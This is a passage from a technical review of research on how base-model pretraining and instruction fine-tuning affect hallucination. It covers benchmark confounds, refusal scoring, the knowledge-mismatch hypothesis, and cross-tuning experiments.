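For both Qwen models, the base version scores about 30 points higher than the tuned version without examples and slightly lower with eight. The zero-shot scores are also hard to believe as a measure of mathematical ability, since the tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama scores higher than the tuned 70-billion-parameter one.

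The base models had an advantage because their 20 attempts varied more than the tuned models' did. Munjal and colleagues made the base models start each attempt with a different first token. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes repeated attempts nearly identical, and required answers in JSON, a structured data format. A base model therefore had roughly 20 distinct tries, while a tuned model had not many more than one. This may explain much of the base models' zero-shot lead, but it doesn't explain why the tuned Qwen models gained about 30 points when the prompt included examples.

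The Leaderboard has a similar weakness. All six of its factuality tests include at least six worked examples, but six of its nine faithfulness tests include none. If examples help base and tuned models by different amounts, as they did on GSM8K, some of the contrast between the factuality and faithfulness scores may come from the prompts.

Small changes in wording seem to matter less. Hong and colleagues tried five versions of the instruction for Natural Questions on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.2 points or less. The chat version scored 4 points lower than the base model on Natural Questions and 6 points higher on TruthfulQA, where they varied the prompt's format and the standard deviations were about 1 point.

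Tuned models may also have been trained on tasks like those in the test, while a base model has only the examples in its prompt. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls a direct comparison unfair for this reason and looks mainly at whether the two versions' scores are correlated. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead gave every model some training on the task before testing it. They used reinforcement learning, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the test questions, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. Before this training, tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base by an average of 27 points. Afterward the gap almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage.

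This method would need changes before researchers could use it to study hallucination, because rewarding the most frequent answer would also strengthen any false answer that a model repeats. Training on supervised examples avoids that problem, but the choice of examples then affects the results. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on one mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

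### Metrics that measure something else

Hong and colleagues also scored the Leaderboard's summaries with FactKB, a classifier trained to judge whether a summary is factually accurate. These are the results for XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.8 | 47.6 | −33.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.3 | 49.2 | −28.1 |
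| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 49.3 | +17.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 39.6 | 67.5 | +27.9 |

By this measure, tuning made Llama much worse and Mistral and Falcon much better. But three of the four tuned models score almost the same, so the opposite changes mostly reflect how the base models responded to a zero-shot request for a summary. A base model that copied a sentence from the article might score very well. Hong and colleagues left FactKB out of their main results because it rated the 13-billion-parameter Llama below the smaller one. With either metric, a large change between base and tuned models may show only that the base model didn't attempt the task.

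Exact-match scoring, which accepts an answer only if it matches the reference answer, can also reward a model for learning the format. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* reports that training on one example per task raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 27% to 97%, and exact-match accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Random guesses in the correct format scored 42.6%, so almost all of the improvement in accuracy could have come from learning the format.

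The program that grades the answers can affect a score as much as the model does. On Math-500, a harder mathematics test, Munjal and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with one grader and 0.8 points higher with another. For Kimi-K2, the base version scored higher with one grader and the tuned version scored higher with the other.

Supported-claim shares are also hard to compare, because researchers differ in how they treat claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. Becker and colleagues exclude these claims, while Guo and Tan sort every claim into supported or not supported. If an answer contains 50 supported claims, 20 false ones and 30 that the evidence doesn't settle, its supported-claim share is 71% when the unsettled claims are excluded and 50% when they count as unsupported.

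### How refusals can inflate a factuality score

Becker and colleagues report FActScore as well as the supported-claim share. They compute the percentage of supported claims in each answer and average over all answers. They count a refusal as 100% supported, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

Let F be the FActScore, r the share of questions refused and A the average score on the questions answered. Then

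F = 100r + (1 − r)A, and so A = (F − 100r) / (1 − r).

The official Qwen 3 4B Instruct refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies and scored 79.3. Its refusal rate r was therefore 0.486, and its average on the other 257 was (79.3 − 48.6) / 0.514, or 59.7. This is close to the 60.5% that Becker and colleagues report when they pool all the claims in its answers.

The next table shows the same calculation for other models in the study. The last column shows what the scores would be if a refusal counted as zero.

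| Model | Refusals | FActScore | Answered only | Refusals count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, tuned on OASST1 | 4 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 243 | 79.3 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 9 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 32.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 200 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 26.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after RL | 229 | 72.4 | 49.1 | 26.6 |

Studies that score refusals differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same models. Qwen 3 Instruct leads the OASST1 version by 45 points on FActScore and by 26 when the score covers only the biographies each model wrote, but it falls slightly behind when refusals count as zero. Under the same three scoring methods, Olmo 3's change from SFT to RL is a gain of 38 points, a gain of 16 and a loss of 6.

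Each of the three scores can skew the comparison. Counting refusals as zero gives "I don't know" the same score as a wholly invented biography. It also gives no credit for detail, even though Qwen 3 Instruct produced 6,100 supported claims in total and the OASST1 version produced 5,061. Scoring only the answers favours models that refuse the hardest questions. This effect can be strong. When Becker and colleagues tuned a model to avoid facts its base didn't know, almost all its refusals were on subjects that the ordinary version had got wrong. Comparing two models only on questions that both answered removes this advantage but leaves out all the other questions.

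Very short answers affect results much as refusals do. In Guo and Tan's test of long answers, 95% of the claims by the tuned version of Dream-7B were supported, compared with 39% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But Dream made only 23 claims in response to 250 prompts, while Qwen made 13,281. Dream also seemed good at spotting invented medicines, largely because it often refused to discuss any medicine. A test that included real medicines would have shown this.

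### Leaked questions, chance and training method

A model may do well on a test because it has already seen the questions. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked for test tasks in the instruction data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models built on LLaMA. Both models improved over LLaMA on tasks with more than one example in the data. This kind of contamination raises only the tuned model's score, so the gain looks like a benefit of tuning.

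Test data that leaks into pretraining can raise a model's scores both before and after fine-tuning, and can make one base model look better than another. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) found that SQuAD 2.0, now one of the Leaderboard's faithfulness tests, overlapped almost completely with its model's pretraining data. But the model did not generally do better on tests with more overlap, so a leak does not always inflate the score.

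Altered questions can help detect memorization. Munjal and colleagues used Math-500 problems altered so that familiar solution methods would fail. Tuned Qwen3-14B's score fell from 78.0% on the original problems to 39.8% on the altered ones with one grader, and from 84.4% to 68.1% with the other. Some of the drop may be because the altered problems are harder. Guo and Tan avoided reused questions by having a language model write new ones from Wikipedia articles. The facts may still have been in the pretraining data, but that is acceptable in a test of what a model learned in pretraining.

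Chance affects training as well as testing. Two runs with different random seeds produce somewhat different models, because the seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Wu and colleagues trained each model three times and averaged the results, but it is common to train each model only once. Becker and colleagues found that one of their models scored 2.3 points lower than another on GSM8K and, after examining the errors, attributed the gap to this kind of variation.

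When a study estimates an interaction, variation between seeds adds to the sampling error from a limited number of test questions. Suppose each model's hallucination rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per model and 500 test questions, the interaction's standard error rises from about 4 points to nearly 6, so a measured interaction of 10 points is less than two standard errors from zero.

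Studies also differ in how much they train and which weights they change. Becker and colleagues made five passes over 3,468 examples, while Wu and colleagues made at most one pass over a much larger set. Many researchers use LoRA to save memory. Instead of changing a weight matrix W directly, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, that means training 131,072 numbers rather than 16.8 million. LoRA can make only some of the changes that full fine-tuning can, so a base model's behaviour that survives LoRA might not survive full fine-tuning on the same data.

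### The minimum for a fair comparison

To test whether the base model changes the effect of instruction data, researchers need at least two base models and two instruction datasets, and they need to fine-tune every model on every dataset. With three seeds per combination, the smallest such design takes 12 fine-tuning runs. They also need to test each base model before fine-tuning.

| Part of the study | Keep the same | Report |
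|---|---|---|
| Base models | Everything except the pretraining choice under study | Exact checkpoints, and any instruction-like text in pretraining or mid-training |
| Instruction data | Examples and number of passes | Answer lengths, share of examples with a supplied text, and overlap with the tests |
| Training | Stages, LoRA or full fine-tuning, and effort spent choosing settings | Final settings and the result for each seed |
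| Prompts | Worked examples, sampling method and length limit | Scores with and without worked examples |
| Scoring | Grader, evidence and rule for undecidable claims | A second metric, and how often the grader agrees with people |
| Refusals | Definition of a refusal | Number of refusals, accuracy on answered questions, and number of supported claims |

Researchers can use released base models to test whether the choice of base matters, but to isolate one pretraining choice, they have to train the bases themselves and match the amount of training. In a good example from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), one copy of Qwen3-14B Base was trained further on equal parts of synthetic documents about animal welfare and educational web text. The control copy received twice as much educational text, so that the totals matched, and both copies were then fine-tuned on the same 200,000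 instruction examples. The extra educational text may have made the control more capable than the original base, but without it, a difference between the copies could have come from either the content of the documents or the amount of training.

Using identical settings for every base model can make a comparison unfair. A learning rate that suits one base may be too high for another, so it is better to try the same number of settings on each base than to use the same rate for all. Using the same prompt for every model can cause a similar problem. Vicuna scored only 0.10 for faithfulness on Wu and colleagues' phrase-copying tasks, partly because it did not follow their prompt template. It scored 0.92 after training on text-based tasks in that format. Researchers should therefore test each model once with a shared prompt and once with the format it was trained on, and report both scores.

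## Fine-tuning on facts the base model does or does not know

Two base models may respond differently to the same instruction data because they learned different facts in pretraining. Suppose a training example gives the birthplace of a minor painter. If the base model has already learned the birthplace, the example trains it to retrieve a stored fact. Otherwise, the example trains it to name a place without stored knowledge to support the answer, and it may then do the same on other questions. According to this mismatch hypothesis, instruction data causes hallucination to the extent that it contains facts the base model doesn't know.

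Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, also describe the opposite mismatch. If the training answer is "I don't know" for a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold what it knows.

The hypothesis makes a fairly precise prediction about interactions. Let u(b,d) be the share of facts in dataset d that base b doesn't know, and suppose the hallucination rate after fine-tuning rises in proportion to it:

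H(b,d) = a(b) + k × u(b,d).

Here a(b) is the rate after tuning on familiar facts only, and k is the cost of unfamiliar ones. The interaction is then

k × {[u(b1,d1) − u(b1,d2)] − [u(b2,d1) − u(b2,d2)]}.

If b2 lacks 10 percentage points more of the facts than b1 in both datasets, the part in braces is zero, even though unfamiliar facts do more harm to b2. An interaction appears only if the knowledge gap differs between the datasets. This could happen if one dataset contains medical examples and one base model saw little medical text.

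### Four degrees of knowledge

Testing the hypothesis first requires finding out what a base model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for Google's PaLM 2-S, using short questions generated from the database Wikidata. They put four worked examples before each question so that the model would answer in the right format. Because the choice of examples can change the answer, they used ten sets of examples. With each set, they collected one greedy answer, made by always picking the most probable token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

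That makes 170 answers per question. Their method, SliCK, uses these answers to sort the questions into four classes:

| Class | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer correct with all ten sets | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer correct with some sets | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
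| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | No correct answer | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown label seems reliable. In the tests that followed, fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly.

### Slow learning, then more errors

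Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions, varying only the percentage that were Unknown. The test questions covered the same 12 kinds of fact but shared no people, places or answers with the training questions, so learning new facts couldn't raise test accuracy. A fall in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it had learned in pretraining.

Accuracy was lower when more of the training questions were Unknown, however long the training lasted, but the reason depended on its length. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference, so they didn't help or do much harm. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every training example, the Unknown ones did harm accuracy, and the harm grew with their share.

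The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones, which explains the difference. At the best stopping point it had learned most of the Known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. To estimate the effect of each kind, the researchers recorded results after every pass and fitted a linear model:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (N_known / N) − 8.3 × (N_unknown / N).

N is the size of the training set, and N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the examples are Unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy with such a set did fall 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes, but the formula's predictions for both accuracies are more than 2 points too low.

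The damage extended to seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, such as who founded a company. On these, the coefficients were 3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Training on unfamiliar locations can therefore make a model worse at naming founders, which suggests that the model learns a general habit of answering without support as well as some wrong facts.

If a model has learned its whole training set, and a share u of the examples in that set are Unknown, the first formula reduces to 44.2 − 15.6u. So k is about 15.6 points for PaLM 2-S on this test. If the same k applied to a base model for which u was 10 percentage points higher, that model would lose about 1.6 points more.

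Training on one class at a time gave a more detailed picture:

| Training questions | Accuracy at best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over Unknown facts, the fine-tuned model wrongly answered almost half the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. New facts may interfere with stored ones, or the model may stop retrieving the stored ones; this experiment can't show which. Accuracy was highest after training on MaybeKnown facts, not HighlyKnown ones, so a developer who kept only the facts a base model knows best would lose some accuracy.

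Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" also prevented most of the damage. With half the examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, while the ordinary version at its best stopping point got 43% right and 57% wrong.

### Guesses that imitate the training data

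Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured damage to existing knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a tuned model answers when it has no relevant knowledge. They argued that on familiar examples, a model can lower its training loss by linking each question to its answer. On unfamiliar examples, it lacks the knowledge to do this, so the easiest way to lower the loss is a "blind guess" that ignores the question. In instruction fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the distribution of answers across the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

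The prediction was tested mainly on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, the tuned model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C. A second model was trained with correct answers spread evenly over all four letters for both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its predictions moved towards that even spread instead.

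Another experiment fine-tuned a model on three versions of a set of trivia questions. When every training question had its true answer, the model gave more false answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were instead answered with "I don't know", the model increasingly said "I don't know" as test questions became less familiar. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigned them to questions at random, and that model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions therefore depends on which training questions are answered with "I don't know", not just how many.

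Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a question with four options, a random guess earns −1.75 on average. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining earned 0, it abstained.

Mismatch between the base model's knowledge and the fine-tuning data could also affect hallucination in a second way. The base model determines which fine-tuning examples are unfamiliar, and so which answers shape the tuned model's guesses when it doesn't know something. Two base models tuned on identical data might therefore make different kinds of errors, even if the same number of examples were unfamiliar to each.

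### A small model trained on a larger model's answers

Wee and Baghdadi tested the hypothesis by changing whose knowledge the training data reflected. They gave trivia questions to LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B and made a training set from each model's replies, keeping the correct answers and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set. The 13B set contains answers that the 7B model couldn't have given, so the hypothesis predicts more errors. Averaged over results after one to five passes, the tuned models answered 17,524 test questions as follows:

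| Training set made from | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model's knowledge | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| 13B model's knowledge | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

The 7B model trained on the 13B set attempted about 1,570 more questions and got half of them right, so correct and wrong answers each rose by 787. This doubled the number of wrong answers. The 13B model knew more, so its training set contained fewer "I don't know" labels, and that difference alone could have made the 7B model answer more often. Wee and Baghdadi recognize the difference in labels but still treat the result as confirmation. Matching the number of these labels in the two sets, as Kang and colleagues did, would have made the test much stronger.

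### Removing claims the base model can't recall

Ordinary instruction data is harder to sort than trivia, because one answer can contain a dozen facts and some advice. Becker and colleagues developed Recall Rewrite to deal with this. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each training answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each reply supports, contradicts or is unrelated to the claim. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting reply and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

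For example, one training answer includes the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen 3 4B's replies gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the 85% figure and kept the rest of the answer. The removed figure is correct, but the method aims to match training answers to what the base model knows.

The method makes some mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 because three of the base model's ten replies named the wrong city, although nine gave the right year. Of the 8,199 claims removed for Qwen, 19% had no contradicting reply. Its rule is also stricter than SliCK's, which counts a fact as known after one correct answer in 170.

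This rule classifies 20.6% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the same OASST1 answers as unknown to Qwen 3 4B and 19.3% as unknown to Olmo 3 7B. If k were 15.6 here too, this gap would make the tuned models' error rates differ by only 0.2 points. The two models scored nearly the same after ordinary fine-tuning on OASST1, which is consistent with that estimate but also with the simpler explanation that unknown claims have no effect.

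### Five ways to build the same training set

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with other ways of limiting the training data to what the base model knows. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. UNIT (2025) keeps the human answers but removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. Becker and colleagues also devised Evidence Rewrite, which starts from the base model's own answers and removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. All the versions in the table use Qwen 3 4B and OASST1 prompts.

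| Training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unchanged | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
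| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite produces the highest share of supported claims on both tests but the least information. On biographies, it cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000 and supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model refused half the requests. UNIT left about 6,100 unsupported claims but kept almost all the supported ones. A user who wants information and can check it might well prefer UNIT.

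The extra caution also makes the model refuse more questions it should answer. In one test, half the questions contained an invented concept and half were genuine. Recall Rewrite raised refusals of the invented half from 51% to 79%, but the precision figures imply that refusals of the genuine half also rose, from 24% to 47%. The model's average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. On the instruction-following benchmark, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

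Recall Rewrite helped Olmo 3 7B less than Qwen. Olmo's supported-claim share rose by 4.8 points on WildHalu and 10.0 on biographies, compared with 7.6 and 20.2 for Qwen. The amount of unknown material can't explain this difference, because the method had removed nearly the same share of claims for each base and inserted almost the same number of refusals, 292 for Olmo and 302 for Qwen. Much of the difference probably comes from how often the tuned models refused, since Olmo declined 120 biographies and Qwen declined 252.

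### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods above differ in several ways, including answer length and the number of refusals in the training data, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on Qwen 3 4B. Each training set paired the same 1,777 prompts with answers and the same 302 with refusals. The sets differed only in which claims the answers contained. Of the knowledge-dependent claims, 100%, 50% or none were known to the base model.

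| Known claims in training | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 5,418 | 97 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 5,806 | 45 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 4,458 | 22 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

This is good evidence that unknown claims in instruction data affect factuality. But the effect isn't proportional to their share, although the formula from Gekhman and colleagues would suggest that it is. Reducing the share of known claims from 100% to 50% lowered the score on biographies by 12 points, while reducing it from 50% to zero had almost no further effect.

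Kang and colleagues' blind guess may explain this. When all the claims in the answers are known, the unfamiliar examples are mainly the 302 refusals, so the model falls back on refusing. Most of the unfamiliar examples have a confident answer when half the claims are unknown, so the model falls back on answering, and removing the remaining known claims doesn't change that. The refusal counts fit this explanation. With the same 302 refusals in training, the model refused 214 biographies in the first case and only 13 in the second.

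The refusals in the training data clearly have their own effect. Cutting them from 302 to 100 in the full Recall Rewrite set reduced refused biographies from 252 to 66 and the supported-claim share from 56.2% to 43.9%. Even the model trained with no known claims scored 3 points higher on biographies than the one trained on the unchanged human answers, where about 79% of knowledge-dependent claims were known. The share of known claims is therefore one of several influences. The experiment also did not fully control answer length, since training answers averaged 16.5 claims in the 100%-known set and 12.6 in the 0%-known set.

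### When self-written training data helps

FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in Becker and colleagues' comparison, although Lin and colleagues, who developed it, had reported a gain of 5.6 points on biographies. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Lin and colleagues measured that gain on Llama 2 70B after both fine-tuning and a DPO stage that rewarded factual answers. Becker and colleagues tested only the fine-tuning step, on a much smaller model whose own answers probably contain more errors.

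Lin and colleagues' pilot study, which was limited to Llama 2 7B and biographies, also gives little sign that self-written answers reduce hallucination by themselves. They compared answers the base model wrote from memory with more accurate ones it wrote using a search system.

| Model | Biographies: claims supported | Correct / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
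| Base model, with search | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on answers from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with search | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring its more factual answers from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring answers with search | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

After fine-tuning, the difference between the two kinds of data was only 2.2 points, and neither fine-tuned model did better than the base model. DPO made the difference much larger. When DPO trained the model to prefer search-based answers over its own, the score fell to 23.5%, even though the preferred answers were more accurate.

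*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests more directly whether more factual training data produces more factual models. It compares Wikipedia text with text that the model wrote itself, and two ways of removing doubtful claims from the latter. The external filter keeps claims that Wikipedia supports. The internal filter uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a claim is true. The researchers trained each probe on a separate set of subjects, using labels from the external filter. They also matched the number of claims in the training texts, because shorter answers tend to be more accurate. These are the percentages of correct claims in biographies:

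| Further training on | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own text, internal filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

Wikipedia text was the most accurate training data, but it produced less factual models than either kind of filtered self-written text. Internally filtered text produced more factual models than externally filtered text in all nine comparisons (three models, each tested on biographies, plots and medical terms), although it was less accurate and one of the differences was only 0.1 points. Unfiltered self-written text beat Wikipedia text in only six of the nine cases, so filtering seems to matter at least as much as the source. Becker and colleagues similarly found that self-written answers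 helped only after they were checked.

The improved answers again contained less information. Mistral's answers shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it declined 29% of requests, up from 1%. Keeping a random subset of claims raised its score by 24 points, so about half its total gain may come from writing less and declining more.

In the same study, training on nearly the same Wikipedia plot summaries raised Mistral's accuracy on plots from 13.6% to 34.4%, but lowered Gemma's from 28.7% to 21.4% and Llama's from 47.4% to 25.8%. Differences in prior knowledge might explain this, but all three were already chat models, so their earlier instruction tuning could also be responsible. Mistral also had much more room to improve because its starting score was very low.

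### How much fine-tuning data was missing from pretraining?

Researchers can also look for the facts in the pretraining text itself, if the developers have published it. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 35,000 fine-tuning examples with OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. For each dataset, they retrieved the 100,000 passages closest to its topics, searched them for text similar to each example, and asked a GPT model whether that text contained the same knowledge and whether it contradicted the example.

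| Type of fine-tuning data | Examples | Absent from the passages | In conflict with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10,000 | 18.6% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning | 8,000 | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| Professional | 9,500 | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| Multilingual | 7,500 | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| All | 35,000 | 19.3% | 14.5% |

The overall rate of absent facts is close to the share of unknown claims that Becker and colleagues found, but the two measure different things. The search covered only a small sample of the corpus, so the true rate of absent facts is probably lower. However, a model may fail to learn a fact that appears in its corpus only once or twice. The higher rates for professional data are more informative because they suggest that the amount of unfamiliar material varies considerably between datasets.

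Pretraining and fine-tuning interact only if the effect of fine-tuning on hallucination differs between base models. Xue and colleagues give some evidence on this. They tested four base models on the same multiple-choice datasets and counted how often each strongly preferred a wrong option.

| Base model | Science (ARC) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Social situations (SocialIQA) | Medicine (MedMCQA) |
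|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12.3% | 10.1% | 11.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 11.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.1% | 10.7% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.5% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 14.3% |

The rate differs between datasets by a similar amount for every model. From common sense to medicine, it rises by 4.4 points for Qwen 7B, 3.8 for Qwen 14B and 4.5 for both Llama models. If unknown facts followed the same pattern, the part in braces in the interaction formula would be at most 0.7 points, and with a k of 15.6, the interaction would be about 0.1 points. However, these are general-purpose models of similar size and age, and a strongly held wrong answer is not the same as a missing fact. The difference could be far larger between a small model and a very large one, or between a model pretrained mostly on English text and one pretrained on many languages.

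### What a single base model can't show

The most controlled experiments here, one by Gekhman and colleagues and the other Becker and colleagues' test of known shares, change the training data and keep one base model. They estimate H(b,d1) − H(b,d2) for that base. Predicting what happens on another base requires assuming that k stays the same, which neither experiment tests. The same examples might teach one base model to guess and another, with a clearer internal signal of what it doesn't know, to abstain. Becker and colleagues' unequal gains for Qwen and Olmo suggest that k may vary, but each model was trained on its own rewritten training set and not on the other's, so differences in the data could also explain the result.

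A closer test of how pretraining affects hallucination would change the base model's knowledge while keeping the instruction data the same. Xue and colleagues did something like this when they continued pretraining several models on documents about the subjects they had failed to learn. On medical questions, this raised the share of training examples the models learned from 65.3% to 82.1%. Increasing the number of training passes from 2 to 10 raised it only to 66.8%. They measured learning and accuracy, not hallucination. A similar treatment also lowered OLMo 2's scores on all six general benchmarks they report, so it changed more than the missing knowledge.

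With one base model, it is also hard to tell whether facts cause harm because they are unfamiliar or because they are difficult to learn. The facts that PaLM 2-S doesn't know probably concern more obscure people and places than the facts it knows, and obscure examples could be harmful for another reason, such as unusual names that are hard to learn. A better test would compare two base models with different knowledge. Researchers could choose one set of facts that only the first model knows and another that only the second knows, then fine-tune each model on each set separately. If unfamiliarity is the cause, each set should harm only the model that doesn't know it.

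## Experiments that exchange base models and instruction data

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the instruction data, researchers can use a factorial design, in which they fine-tune every base model on every dataset. This lets them estimate the average effect of each factor and the interaction, which is how much the effect of the dataset depends on the base model. Testing several base models on one dataset shows only how the tuned models differ, while testing one base model on several datasets provides no information about other base models. A factorial design also uses training runs efficiently, because every fine-tuned model counts in both comparisons.

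*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the clearest example, though it measures cognitive biases rather than hallucination. It uses a method called cross-tuning to investigate whether chat models' biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, come from pretraining or from instruction data.

### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 is a set of conversations, and Flan is a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers. OLMo-7B's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5-11B's developers had tuned it on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained 12 models, using three random seeds for each combination of base model and dataset. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

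The study tested 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if the model shifts as a biased person would, negative if it shifts the other way, and near zero if it doesn't shift consistently. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each.

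The researchers chose these two base models because earlier tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. The table gives the scores for logically valid arguments and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Scores for the tuned models are averages over three seeds.

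| | Untuned | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Belief bias, T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| MMLU, OLMo-7B | 28.6% | 46% | 47% |
| MMLU, T5-11B | 23.0% | 47% | 51% |

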